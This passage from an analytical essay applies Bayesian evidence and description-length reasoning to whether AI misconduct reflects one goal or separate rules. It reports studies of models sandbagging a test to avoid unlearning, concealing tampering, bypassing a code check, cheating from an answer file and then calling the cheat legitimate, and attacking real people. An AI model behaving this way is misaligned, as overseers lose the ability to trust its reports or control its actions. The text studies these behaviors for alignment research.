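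Assuming 100 runs per condition, the independent triggers fit the six rates better by about 4 bits, or 18 to 1. Both explanations have four adjustable numbers, so neither is more flexible. The result is modest evidence for independent triggers, though a single goal that combined the concerns differently might fit better. The evidence also rests on comparisons that stood out because the last one was surprising.

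### Choosing tests by expected evidence

Before running a test, an analyst can calculate how much it is likely to help. If the true hypothesis predicts misconduct with probability p and its rival predicts it with probability q, then

expected bits per run = p × log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) × log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q))

If the true hypothesis gives a behavior a 90% probability and its rival gives it 10%, each run yields about 2.5 bits of evidence on average, so reaching 10 bits takes about four runs. If the probabilities are 60% and 50%, each run yields about 0.03 bits on average, and reaching 10 bits takes about 345 runs.

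The average amount of evidence per run depends on which hypothesis is true. If one hypothesis predicts the behavior in 1% of runs and the other in 50%, each run yields on average 0.9 bits of evidence when the first is true and 2.3 bits when the second is. An analyst who doesn't know which is true should calculate both figures.

For Kimi K2.5, an email to the board would barely distinguish an ethical goal with a planner from a protective goal, since both predict frequent disclosure. An email to a reporter would distinguish them better. If the analyst predicts 65% disclosure under the ethical goal and 20% under the protective goal, each run yields between 0.6 and 0.7 bits on average, whichever goal is true.

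Another useful test would keep the ethical content and remove the other concerns. Disclosure should stay at 65% if the model has a purely ethical goal, but fall to about 46% if it has independent triggers. The second figure follows because the other concerns alone produced disclosure in 35% of runs, so an ethical trigger would have to fire in about 46% of runs to bring the total to 65%. The two predictions are fairly close, so if the triggers are real, it would take more than 90 runs to gain 10 bits of evidence for them.

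### Many runs of one prompt

Those run counts assume that each hypothesis predicts an exact rate for the prompt in use, but small wording changes can shift the actual rate by many percentage points. Singh and colleagues wrote a variant in which the surveillance helped authorities relocate people to make way for infrastructure. The model disclosed it in 62% of runs. A general statement that the operations were lawful lowered this to 33%, while a statement citing specific laws, meant to remove the same concern, lowered it only to 46%.

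Suppose that one hypothesis predicts a rate of 60% and another 50%, but differences in wording make the rates of individual prompts vary around the predicted rate with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If the first hypothesis is true and the analyst ignores wording, 1,000 runs of one prompt appear to provide 29 bits of evidence. But those runs precisely measure only that prompt's own rate, which provides about 0.7 bits on average. Ten prompts with different wording would provide up to 7 bits if their deviations from the predicted rate are independent. It would then make sense to run each prompt a few dozen times and use the remaining runs for new wordings and, as with the 8-bit limit, new scenario types.

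Runs that share an opening are even less independent. In another test by Singh and colleagues, a model has to find a secret number from unreliable hints, but it can cheat by reading a file that contains the answer. Kimi K2.5 cheated in 6 of 99 runs. The researchers then took the first paragraph of reasoning from one of those six and had the model continue from it repeatedly. It cheated in 25 of 29 continuations. These continuations are useful for estimating how often the model cheats after that opening, but they provide very little evidence about how often such openings occur. Pooling the two sets would give a cheating rate of 24%, which describes neither the model's usual behavior nor its behavior after that opening.

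### Testing on situations held back

An explanation that fits the observed rates may still fail in a new situation. To check this, the analyst can fit it to some scenario types and score its predictions on the rest. For example, if the analyst fits the protective goal only to the rates for investors, the acquirer, the reporter and the landlords, assuming 25 runs each, it predicts disclosure rates of about 60% for the board and 21% each for the regulator and the newsletter. The actual rates were 88% for the board, 23% for the regulator and 16% for the newsletter.

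With these predictions fixed, the 75 held-out runs take 56.5 bits under the goal hypothesis, compared with 75 bits if each run is predicted at 50%. This 18.5-bit gap, or odds of nearly 400,000 to 1, overstates the evidence for the goal, because the rule hypothesis would not keep predicting 50% after the model repeatedly disclosed to the board. If both hypotheses can update after every run, the goal takes 55.1 bits and the separate rates take 56.3. The goal then leads by only 1.2 bits, because the test added only three new recipients.

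Even this was not a proper held-out test, because the analyst had used all seven rates to draw the distinction between recipients with and without money at stake. For a proper test, the analyst would choose new recipients, such as a pension fund about to buy shares and a university ethics committee, and record the predictions before running it.

Singh and colleagues suggest measuring how well researchers understand a behavior by how well they predict it in held-out conditions. In the test they recommend, the model takes a math evaluation and finds a note explaining that someone made the questions too easy, to keep AI models from being assessed for use in autonomous weapons. Afterward it must say whether it noticed anything suspicious. DeepSeek R1 concealed the tampering in 46.9% of runs when the note came from an earlier instance of itself, and in 7.4% when it came from a whistleblowing employee.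 The researchers attribute the difference to a wish to be consistent with itself. R1 also concealed the tampering more often for its earlier instance than for the employee when the reason given was surveillance or the model's own retirement.

Researchers could easily vary the source of the tampering and the reason for it, for example in a grid of five sources and five reasons. Separate rules could need 25 concealment rates, one for each combination. If each source and each reason instead shifts the log-odds of concealment by a fixed amount, 9 numbers are enough, and the analyst can use part of the grid to predict the rest. This might work for R1. For DeepSeek v3.2, which source was more persuasive depended on the reason, and Singh and colleagues would have little confidence in predictions for new combinations.

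Held-out tests can also vary the strength of a single feature. *If we had a misalignment warning shot, would we be able to tell?* (2026) describes a coding task given to Kimi K2 Thinking. A check blocked the model from saving its work because the code already contained errors, and in 13% of runs the model bypassed the check instead of fixing them all. The investigators predicted that a model avoiding effort would do this less often as the number of errors fell, and the rate did decline smoothly. A single rule triggered by "many errors" would be more likely to produce a sudden drop, although several rules with different thresholds could also produce a smooth decline.

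The post defines motivations as simple factors that help explain behavior across many contexts, which is close to a description-length criterion. It leaves open how to tell a single coherent motivation from a "kludge of heuristics". The related paper *Model Incrimination* (2026) covers six test environments and attributes the shortcuts to a real disposition toward options that take less effort. Its conclusion about whether Kimi K2 Thinking believed it was going against the user's wishes is less certain, because the evidence consists mostly of signs that did not appear.

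### The dispute over o3

Another test concerns deliberate underperformance, often called sandbagging. A model takes an arithmetic test after reading that a score above 50% will prevent its deployment and lead to training that erases its arithmetic knowledge. DeepSeek R1 scored 50% or lower in about 60% of runs, and OpenAI's o3 did so in 31.6%. These low scores might reflect a goal of being deployed or an interpretation of the prompt as a sign that the user wanted a low score.

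Kroiz and Singh (2026), in *How to design environments for understanding model motives*, investigated the second possibility. R1's written reasoning often quoted a line from the prompt saying that the developers wanted to determine whether the model could be deployed, and then concluded that R1 was supposed to stay below the threshold. Kroiz and Singh tried two sets of edits that removed this line and made the documentation read less like an instruction. R1's rate fell to 6.5% with one set and 4.2% with the other, and o3's fell as low as zero. They concluded that both models' underperformance was entirely due to confusion.

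The strength of this evidence depends on what a deployment-seeking model would have done after the edits. Suppose an analyst expects a 1% rate of underperformance if the model was confused and an unchanged 31.6% if it was seeking deployment. Then 100 hypothetical runs without underperformance would favor confusion by 53 bits. But the edits might have stopped a deployment-seeking model from underperforming too, for example because one of them included a comment telling models to ignore the section on consequences. If the analyst gives that a probability of one-half, the same runs would favor confusion by only 1 bit. More runs would not help, because the uncertainty is about how the edits work.

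A researcher who had worked on an earlier study of o3 objected along these lines in a public exchange. The researcher argued that some combination of edits can almost always make misconduct disappear, so its disappearance reveals little about the motive. Singh's team replied that its edits had specifically targeted confusion, and that it had developed them on R1 and applied them to o3 without further searching. The team also argued that the earlier study's results could fit confusion, because the prompt's line about deployment seemed to have been present throughout that study's comparison of consequences. Each side thus argued that some of the other's results fit either explanation.

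The critic then produced results from prompts without that line. With a minimal prompt, the threat of unlearning and non-deployment still lowered o3's accuracy by 10.6%. In most prompt versions, harmless consequences such as losing points or updating a spreadsheet had no statistically significant effect. Singh's side accepted that these results answered its objection and called its published conclusion about o3 an oversight.

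The remaining disagreement was narrower than it first seemed. The critic claimed only that some of o3's underperformance came from seeking deployment, while Singh's side asked whether there was strong evidence that this was the main cause. A single Bayes factor between "confused" and "deployment-seeking" cannot answer both questions. An analyst would need a mixture, similar to the hypotheses with exceptions, in which the share of runs due to each cause is unknown. The new results would then be strong evidence against a deployment-seeking share of zero but would be consistent with a wide range of larger shares.

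### Telling a model that its target is real

The same reasoning applies to the attack on real people by Claude Mythos 5. The model may attack only when it believes it is in a simulation. However, when the UK AI Security Institute replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person, the attack rate did not fall (*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, October 2026).

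If a simulation trigger causes the attacks, they should become less frequent after such a statement, provided that the model believes it. Suppose, for illustration, that the model attacks in 60% of runs with or without the statement, and that the simulation hypothesis predicts a drop to 10%. Each run with the statement would then count against the simulation hypothesis by 1.1 bits on average.

Checking whether the model believed the statement is harder. When asked, it often admitted that an attack would do harm, which suggests that it understood the stakes, but it might have reasoned differently during the task. The analyst should therefore assign some probability to the statement having had no effect on the model's beliefs. This weakens the evidence in the same way as the uncertainty about the o3 edits.

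The replay is less useful for judging whether the model has one goal or many rules. Attacks should not drop if the model has a goal of completing the exercise at any cost, or if it has a habit of attacking whatever system is within reach. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could offer an easier, legitimate way to complete the exercise. A model with the goal should usually take it, while a model with the habit should keep attacking.

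Anthropic could not identify a single root cause for the four incidents it investigated, but it found that biased reasoning had decreased across its production models over time, and it suspects that changes to its training environments are responsible. Failing to find a common cause is weak evidence for separate rules, since an investigation can miss one. The decline could be more informative if researchers measured it by scenario type. If one tendency lies behind the misconduct, its effects should decrease even in situations the new training did not cover, whereas separate rules would more likely persist there. Anthropic's pre-release tests now include a cybersecurity exercise with a misconfiguration and no permitted solution, which provides another scenario type to compare.

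### What gets reported

The o3 critic's point about edits applies to any search for a revealing result. An analyst who tries 40 changes to a prompt and reports only the one that supports a favorite hypothesis has left out most of the evidence. Kroiz and Singh describe building and revising more than 20 environments, and they recommend keeping those that produce surprising behavior with an unclear cause. This is sensible for practicing investigations, but the resulting collection cannot be used to estimate how often models behave this way.

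*If we had a misalignment warning shot* lists ten cases in which alarming behavior turned out to have a benign explanation, such as a model interpreting planted search results as an attack on itself. Such explanations are common enough to check for. But the cases were chosen to make that point, so an analyst should not use ten out of ten as the prior probability of a benign explanation.

The same post suggests changing one's mind very little when a prediction fails, because the experiment may have been badly built. If an analyst counts successes in full and ignores failures, even a false hypothesis will gain support. Suppose a false hypothesis predicts some behavior with 90% probability, while the true one predicts it with 10%. On average, one test in ten will show the behavior and add 3.2 bits in favor of the false hypothesis. The other nine should each subtract 3.2 bits, but the analyst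 ignores them. After ten tests, the false hypothesis leads by 3.2 bits on average, or 9 to 1, although counting every test would put it about 25 bits behind.

The prediction can instead account for the possibility of a bad test. Suppose the test has a 30% chance of not working, in which case the behavior occurs only 10% of the time. The hypothesis then predicts the behavior with probability 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 66%. A success adds 2.7 bits and a failure subtracts 1.4, so failures still count against the hypothesis.

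This matters when judging whether Kimi K2 Thinking tried to hide its shortcuts. The investigators let it choose how much of its work a reviewer would see. They expected a model that was hiding something to choose the narrow option more often, but they never saw this pattern in Kimi. Perhaps Kimi had nothing to hide, or perhaps it suspected a test or did not understand the choice. Running the same test on a model told to hide its work would help. If that model reliably chose the narrow option, the analyst could lower the 30%, and Kimi's behavior would be stronger evidence that it was not hiding anything.

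### Written reasoning as evidence

Reading a model's reasoning is often the best way to come up with hypotheses. The idea that R1 wanted to be consistent with its earlier instance, for example, came from lines in its reasoning such as "We are the same model". But an analyst who finds a hypothesis this way should score it on other runs.

A model's stated motives can also differ from what drives its behavior. When Singh and colleagues required Kimi K2.5 to justify its edits, it mentioned protecting investors and complying with the law in nearly every run that disclosed the surveillance, and ethics in 84% of them. Yet removing the ethical content had by far the largest effect.

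Its answers also changed with the question. When the options were protecting the investors, holding the company accountable, and "other", it chose protection in all 70 runs. When the researchers asked it to rank five motives, it usually put human rights first, while protecting investors came fourth. If a model with an ethical goal would also have chosen protection from the short list, the 70 identical answers are little evidence for a protective goal, because the Bayes factor stays close to 1 however many times the researchers ask.

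Models may also judge their own conduct leniently. After Kimi K2 Thinking cheated in the secret-number test, it called its solution legitimate in 16 of 20 follow-ups. It never called the same kind of run legitimate when the researchers presented it as someone else's work. In 4 of 20 separate follow-ups, which the researchers described to it as part of a security audit, it claimed to have found the number by searching properly.

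Researchers can test whether a model's written reasoning affects its behavior by changing that reasoning. Singh and colleagues had R1 rewrite its reasoning repeatedly, rejecting any sentence about who wrote the note. Concealment fell from 46.9% to 33.0%. Changing the author to an employee had lowered it to 7.4%, so removing the sentences reproduced only about a third of that effect. The rest may have come from reasoning that the filter missed or that R1 never wrote down.

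An analyst can include a model's written reasoning in a Bayes factor by estimating how often the model would make a given statement under each hypothesis. If a model with an ethical goal would mention ethics in 84% of runs and a model with separate triggers would do so in 80%, each mention would favor the goal by only 0.07 bits. The analyst must also avoid counting a thought and the action that follows it as independent evidence. In the secret-number test, whether Kimi K2 Thinking considered cheating in its reasoning almost perfectly predicted whether it cheated, so the action adds very little once the analyst has scored the thought.

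## What a simplicity score cannot decide

In the invented record, the goal "keep the task from being stopped" had a 21.6-bit lead over four separate rules. This assumed that one of the 32 features was "the task is about to be stopped". In a language with no way to describe threats in general, the goal's description would have to list each of the four situations to prevent. It would then take 34.6 bits, 4.0 more than the four rules, so the comparison would favor the rules even though the runs were the same.

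### The invariance theorem

A theorem about general-purpose programming languages limits how much the choice of language can matter. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a piece of data x is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs it. For any two general-purpose languages A and B, there is a constant c such that, for every x,

|K_A(x) − K_B(x)| ≤ c

A computer that understands only A can run a program written in B if an interpreter for B is placed in front of the program. The shortest program in A is therefore longer than the shortest program in B by at most the length of that interpreter. The same holds with A and B swapped, so c is the length of the longer interpreter.

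Because c does not depend on x, it matters less as the data grow. *The Relativity of Induction* (2020) concludes, in Bayesian terms, that a finite amount of evidence eventually overrides any difference in priors that comes from the choice of language. But Grünwald warns that the theorem gives little guidance for small samples, where the winning hypothesis may depend on arbitrary details of a language's syntax. *Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines* (Soler-Toscano, Zenil and colleagues, 2012) points out that the constant can also be arbitrarily large.

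*Binary Lambda Calculus and Combinatory Logic* (Tromp, 2006) gives the lengths of interpreters for two minimal programming languages. Written in lambda calculus, an interpreter for combinatory logic takes 124 bits and an interpreter for lambda calculus takes 210 bits. Roger Penrose's universal Turing machine, which can imitate any other Turing machine, takes 5,495 bits. By comparison, listing the outcomes of all 160 runs in the invented record takes 160 bits without any hypothesis.

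A change of language can lengthen one hypothesis by up to c bits and shorten the other by as much, so the difference between them can shift by up to 2c. If c were 124, the shift could be 248 bits. Each new scenario type adds at most one bit to the goal's lead over the plain table, so it would take roughly 250 types to be sure that the lead survives the change. This is the worst case, and two sensible languages may well differ by only a few bits on simple hypotheses. But the theorem doesn't guarantee this, and even a few bits would be enough to change several of the verdicts on the invented record.

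### Rules that contain a planner

General-purpose languages also blur the distinction between goals and rules. Orseau and colleagues noted that a device that can be any computer program may contain a planner and a goal. If the planner, which turns any agent's goal into actions, takes b bits, an agent with an ℓ-bit goal can also be described as a device in ℓ + b bits.

If every description of ℓ bits has prior weight 2^(−ℓ), the devices together give any record at least 2^(−b) times the probability that the agents give it. If b is 200, the agent description cannot lead by more than 200 bits, however long the observations continue. A speed prior greatly weakens this limit because it also penalizes the device for the time it spends planning.

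### Many goals behind one policy

Rules can also be made to look like goals. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask whether favoring simple explanations is enough to infer people's preferences from their behavior. They describe a person by a reward function R, which gives each action in each state a value from −1 to 1, and a planner p, which turns R into a policy π. The policy specifies the person's action in every state. A planner and reward function fit the policy if p(R) = π.

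"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" assumes that the observer already knows the whole policy, so further observation cannot help. Even so, any reward function fits any policy, given a suitable planner. Most of these pairs of planner and reward function may be too contrived to be short, but three of them are short for every policy.

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
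| Ignores the reward and always follows π | 0 for every action |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the action that π takes, 0 for any other |
| Reversed: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the action that π takes, 0 for any other |

Suppose the shortest planner-reward pair that fits the person's policy π takes 1,000 bits. Applying that planner to that reward produces π, so π can be described in barely more than 1,000 bits. Each pair in the table needs only π and a short instruction such as "give a reward of 1 for whatever π does". If deriving π and adding the instruction take no more than 20 extra bits in total, each of the three pairs takes at most 1,020 bits. The pair that captures the person's real preferences can therefore be at most 20 bits shorter than any of them.

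This result is proven for any language that can express the steps in at most c bits. Armstrong and Mindermann call such a language "c-reasonable", but which values of c are reasonable is a matter of judgment. They acknowledge that one could invent a language that gives the true pair a one-character name and makes every other pair extremely long.

They also conjecture that the true pair is considerably longer than the three in the table. To describe a person's irrationality fully, one would have to measure every bias, such as how much an irrelevant number changes what the person will pay for chocolate or wine. People also disagree about what counts as irrational, and nobody has found a simple procedure for extracting preferences from behavior. These arguments show that the true pair is complicated, but not that the policy has a much shorter description, because a person's real aims and ways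 of planning might be the simplest thing that produces the behavior. If so, the true pair would be slightly shorter than the other three.

That objection doesn't affect their result about reversed signs. Whatever the true pair is, reversing both the planner and the reward gives the same behavior, with a description of nearly the same length. In the invented record, a model that wants the task stopped, but always picks the answer least likely to achieve this, gives the same false reports as a model that wants the task to continue. Simplicity can favor the second description only by the few bits needed to state the reversal.

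Penalizing computing time doesn't remove the problem either, since a planner that ignores its reward runs as fast as the policy. Limiting the complexity of only the reward or only the planner also fails, because a reward of zero and a greedy planner both have very short descriptions. Requiring the reward and planner to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs in the table, but a combination that uses the first pair in some states and the second pair in the rest could still meet this requirement.

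### Rules restated as a goal

An analyst can turn any set of rules into a "goal" in the same way, by rewarding the model for following the rules and adding a greedy planner. If this takes a bits, the goal hypothesis gives any record at least 2^(−a) times the probability that the rule hypothesis gives it. Combined with the interpreter for agents, this puts limits on both sides:

−a ≤ log₂(Bayes factor for a goal) ≤ b

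With a = 20 and b = 200, for example, the goal hypothesis could never score more than 20 bits worse or 200 bits better than the local-rules hypothesis, however many runs and scenario types were tested. If both translations were short, no behavior could produce a decisive result. The analyst therefore has to restrict the admissible goals and planners in advance.

One option is to admit only goals about outcomes, as MacDermott and colleagues do when they exclude a system's own actions. This rules out a reward for each act, but it is easy to get around because "the operator has received a false report" is formally an outcome too. Limiting the length of goals is more effective. If a goal can only be to promote or prevent one of 32 features, there are 64 possible goals. With a fixed planner, each goal predicts one pattern of false reports across the eight scenario types, so at least 192 of the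 256 possible patterns match no goal. Some records could then count heavily against the goal hypothesis.

The analyst also has to choose the planner before the runs, for example one that picks the best available answer 90% of the time. This excludes planners that ignore the reward or work against it. Armstrong and Mindermann call such choices "normative assumptions" because observation alone cannot supply them. It seems sensible to defend this choice by arguing that a model that plans well on assigned tasks probably doesn't work against its own aims, but that argument already assumes the model was trying to complete the assigned tasks.

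Limiting the rules to conditions built from 32 features solves the other half of the problem, because such rules cannot express a planner. Grünwald recommends restricted languages on practical grounds, because no computer program can find the shortest description of every data set in a general-purpose language, but a program can do so in a suitably restricted one. But a restricted language will miss some regularities.

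### Choosing a language

Choosing the language before the runs keeps the analyst from tailoring it to the results. But two analysts who chose different languages in advance could still disagree about whether the goal or the rules compress the invented record better.

In reply to the charge of arbitrariness, Grünwald says the method does not allow just any code. For hypotheses with adjustable settings, the refined version of minimum description length prescribes a code based on how many distinguishable predictions the hypothesis can make. In one of his examples, two laws with two adjustable numbers each relate a light's intensity to its perceived brightness. When researchers generated small samples from one law, the other fitted better in 67% of cases because it is more flexible, and that flexibility doesn't depend on how the law is worded.

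In the invented record, this reply applies to the bits for unknown rates and, once the analyst has settled on the eight scenario types, to the 8 bits for choosing among 256 tables. It doesn't apply to the bits for stating a particular goal or trigger, which depend on the available concepts. For those, the analyst can report the result in several languages. The table below uses 32 features throughout.

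| Language | Goal's lead over four rules (bits) | Goal's lead over one broad rule (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| One feature describes all the threats | 21.6 | −1.0 |
| The same, but rules must state their response | 27.9 | 0.6 |
| Describing the threats takes two features | 15.6 | −1.0 |
| No features describe the threats in general | −4.0 | No such rule |

The goal scores better than the four rules in every language that can describe the threats in general terms, but none of the languages clearly separates the goal from a single broad rule.

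Research on the complexity of short strings gives some reason to expect agreement between languages. Soler-Toscano and colleagues counted how often each short string of 0s and 1s came out of the roughly 27 trillion Turing machines with five states and two symbols, and treated frequent strings as simple. *Algorithmic complexity for psychology* (2014) reports that the results correlate with those from very different kinds of computation, such as cellular automata. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) suggests that "natural" models of computation may rank strings in the same order even when they disagree about the lengths. But a correlation across many strings doesn't guarantee that languages will agree on which of two hypotheses is shorter when the two are close in length.

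Applying such a measure directly to a test record would also be a mistake, because the score would depend on the order of the rows. If 1 marks frequent false reports and 0 marks rare ones, the invented record's pattern is 11110000, which looks simple only because the table lists the threats first. In another row order, the same behavior could produce 10010110.

Testing new types of scenario helps when the competing descriptions predict different behavior. Suppose a fifth person threatens to stop the task. The "goal" of following the original four rules predicts a true report, while the goal of keeping the task going predicts a false one. But no new scenario can separate the goal of keeping the task going from its sign-reversed counterpart, because both always predict the same behavior.

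### If goals depend on the observer

Rajcic and Søgaard deny that goal-directedness is an objective property of a system. In their view, measuring it only shows how well a formal model fits the system. Part of their argument is that a goal can be described at different levels of detail. A mouse that runs toward cheese may want that particular piece, any cheese at all, or just an end to its hunger, and one can always make the goal more specific. A goal may also lie partly outside the agent, since the mouse might be aware only of looking for something yellow.

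Rajcic and Søgaard also trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, and trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. They conclude that networks do not encode goals directly, but acknowledge that the classifiers' limitations might explain the result. The experiment seems weak evidence about large language models, because the networks only sorted artificial data points into two classes and the classifiers used weights instead of activations.

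*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion by philosophical argument rather than formal proof. It argues that whether something is an agent depends on where the observer draws its boundary and what the observer counts as the source of an action, a meaningful goal, or adaptation. A broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20 degrees perfectly fits the goal of doing so. With language models, the boundary is often unclear. A goal written in the system prompt belongs to the agent if the prompt is part of the agent, and to its environment otherwise.

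If Rajcic and Søgaard are right, "the model has one goal" is neither true nor false until someone specifies the situations, outcomes, admissible goals, planner and language. Once analysts agree on these, the comparison can still be objective, because anyone can check which description better predicts new runs. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that measures of goal-directedness can be useful if researchers state their assumptions and apply the measures in appropriate settings. They would prefer to run realistic simulations and observe, for example, how persistent a behavior is as conditions change. An analyst could score the records of these simulations in the same way as other tests.

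Some questions about the level of detail can also be tested. If a manager offers to replace the current task with another, a model whose goal is to finish this task should resist, while a model whose goal is only to stay in operation has no reason to.

How much the remaining ambiguity matters depends on what the description is for. The forum post *preferences as an instinctive stance* distinguishes attributing preferences to predict behavior from attributing them in order to satisfy them. Someone who only wants to predict a model's misconduct can ignore the choice between two descriptions that agree in every situation, but the choice matters to someone who wants to give the model what it wants, because a goal and its sign-reversed version call for opposite treatment. It also matters to a developer who plans to retrain the model, since retraining might affect a goal and a set of rules differently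 even if they have produced the same behavior so far.

### Evidence from inside the model

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker game in which Alice must either call Bob's bet or fold. She may want to win his money, or she may want to lose so that he is flattered and falls for her. Either motive could explain a call, since she may expect to win or to lose. Her algorithm could show which motive she has. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one-half, while another estimates it from Bob's behavior and calls if it is below one-half. But the algorithm shows her motive only if the variable called "chance of winning" stands for that. In a neural network, researchers have to work out what the variables stand for.

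In a study published in February 2026, Arghal and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B navigate 300 mazes, ten times each. The mazes varied across five sizes and six wall densities. The model could see the whole maze as text and chose one move at a time. Rotating or mirroring a maze, or swapping the start and the goal, made no statistically significant difference to its performance. If the model had relied on rules tied to particular directions or layouts, these changes would probably have made a difference.

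Other mazes contained a key. When the model needed it to open a door, the model reached the goal in every run. When there was no door, so the key was useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went toward the key. This behavior looks like a goal combined with a local habit. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress, for example from games.

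A nonlinear probe that reconstructed the maze from the model's activations identified a cell's contents correctly about 70% of the time. On mazes where it reached 75.7%, a linear probe reached only 39.1%. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal in the reconstructed maze. The share of wrong moves that the reconstruction could explain ranged from 37.4% in the most mazelike grids to 88.4% in some of the most open ones.

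Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves all at once from its activations. It got the first move right 41.5% of the time before the model had reasoned and 66.5% afterward, compared with 25% for random guessing. Before reasoning, it got all of the first five moves right in 7.3% of cases. Random guessing would achieve 0.1%, but this is easy to beat because paths often continue in the same direction. The overall accuracy of the reconstructed maze fell from 75% to 60% after reasoning, so the model seems to shift from representing its surroundings to choosing the next step.

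These results fit a model that plans toward a goal, but they do not rule out local rules. A rule such as "if the goal is to the right, move right" also requires the model to represent where the goal is. Traces of later moves favor planning somewhat more, since following a local rule doesn't require preparing the fifth move in advance. The prompt also stated the model's goal, so the study doesn't show that the same methods would find a goal acquired in training.

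It also does not establish that the information the probes found causes the model's choices. The researchers replaced some of the model's activations with ones from a maze where its position or the goal had moved. This changed the model's moves only when they replaced activations in all layers at once, and only at the text of the maze or just before the answer. There was no effect when they replaced activations in a single layer at the positions where the probes had worked.

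Internal evidence could help settle which language is appropriate for the model in the invented record. Researchers could train a probe to detect threats from the operator, the manager and the auditor, then test it on threats from the client. If the probe worked there too, the model would probably have a general concept of a threat to the task, and a language without that concept would describe the model poorly. Researchers could then suppress the concept in the activations. If false reports became rare in all four situations, it would be hard to argue that the model has four separate triggers, although the result would fit a single broad rule as well as a goal. If nothing changed, researchers would learn little, because Arghal and colleagues also failed to change behavior by altering single layers, even though their probes could read the maze from those layers.
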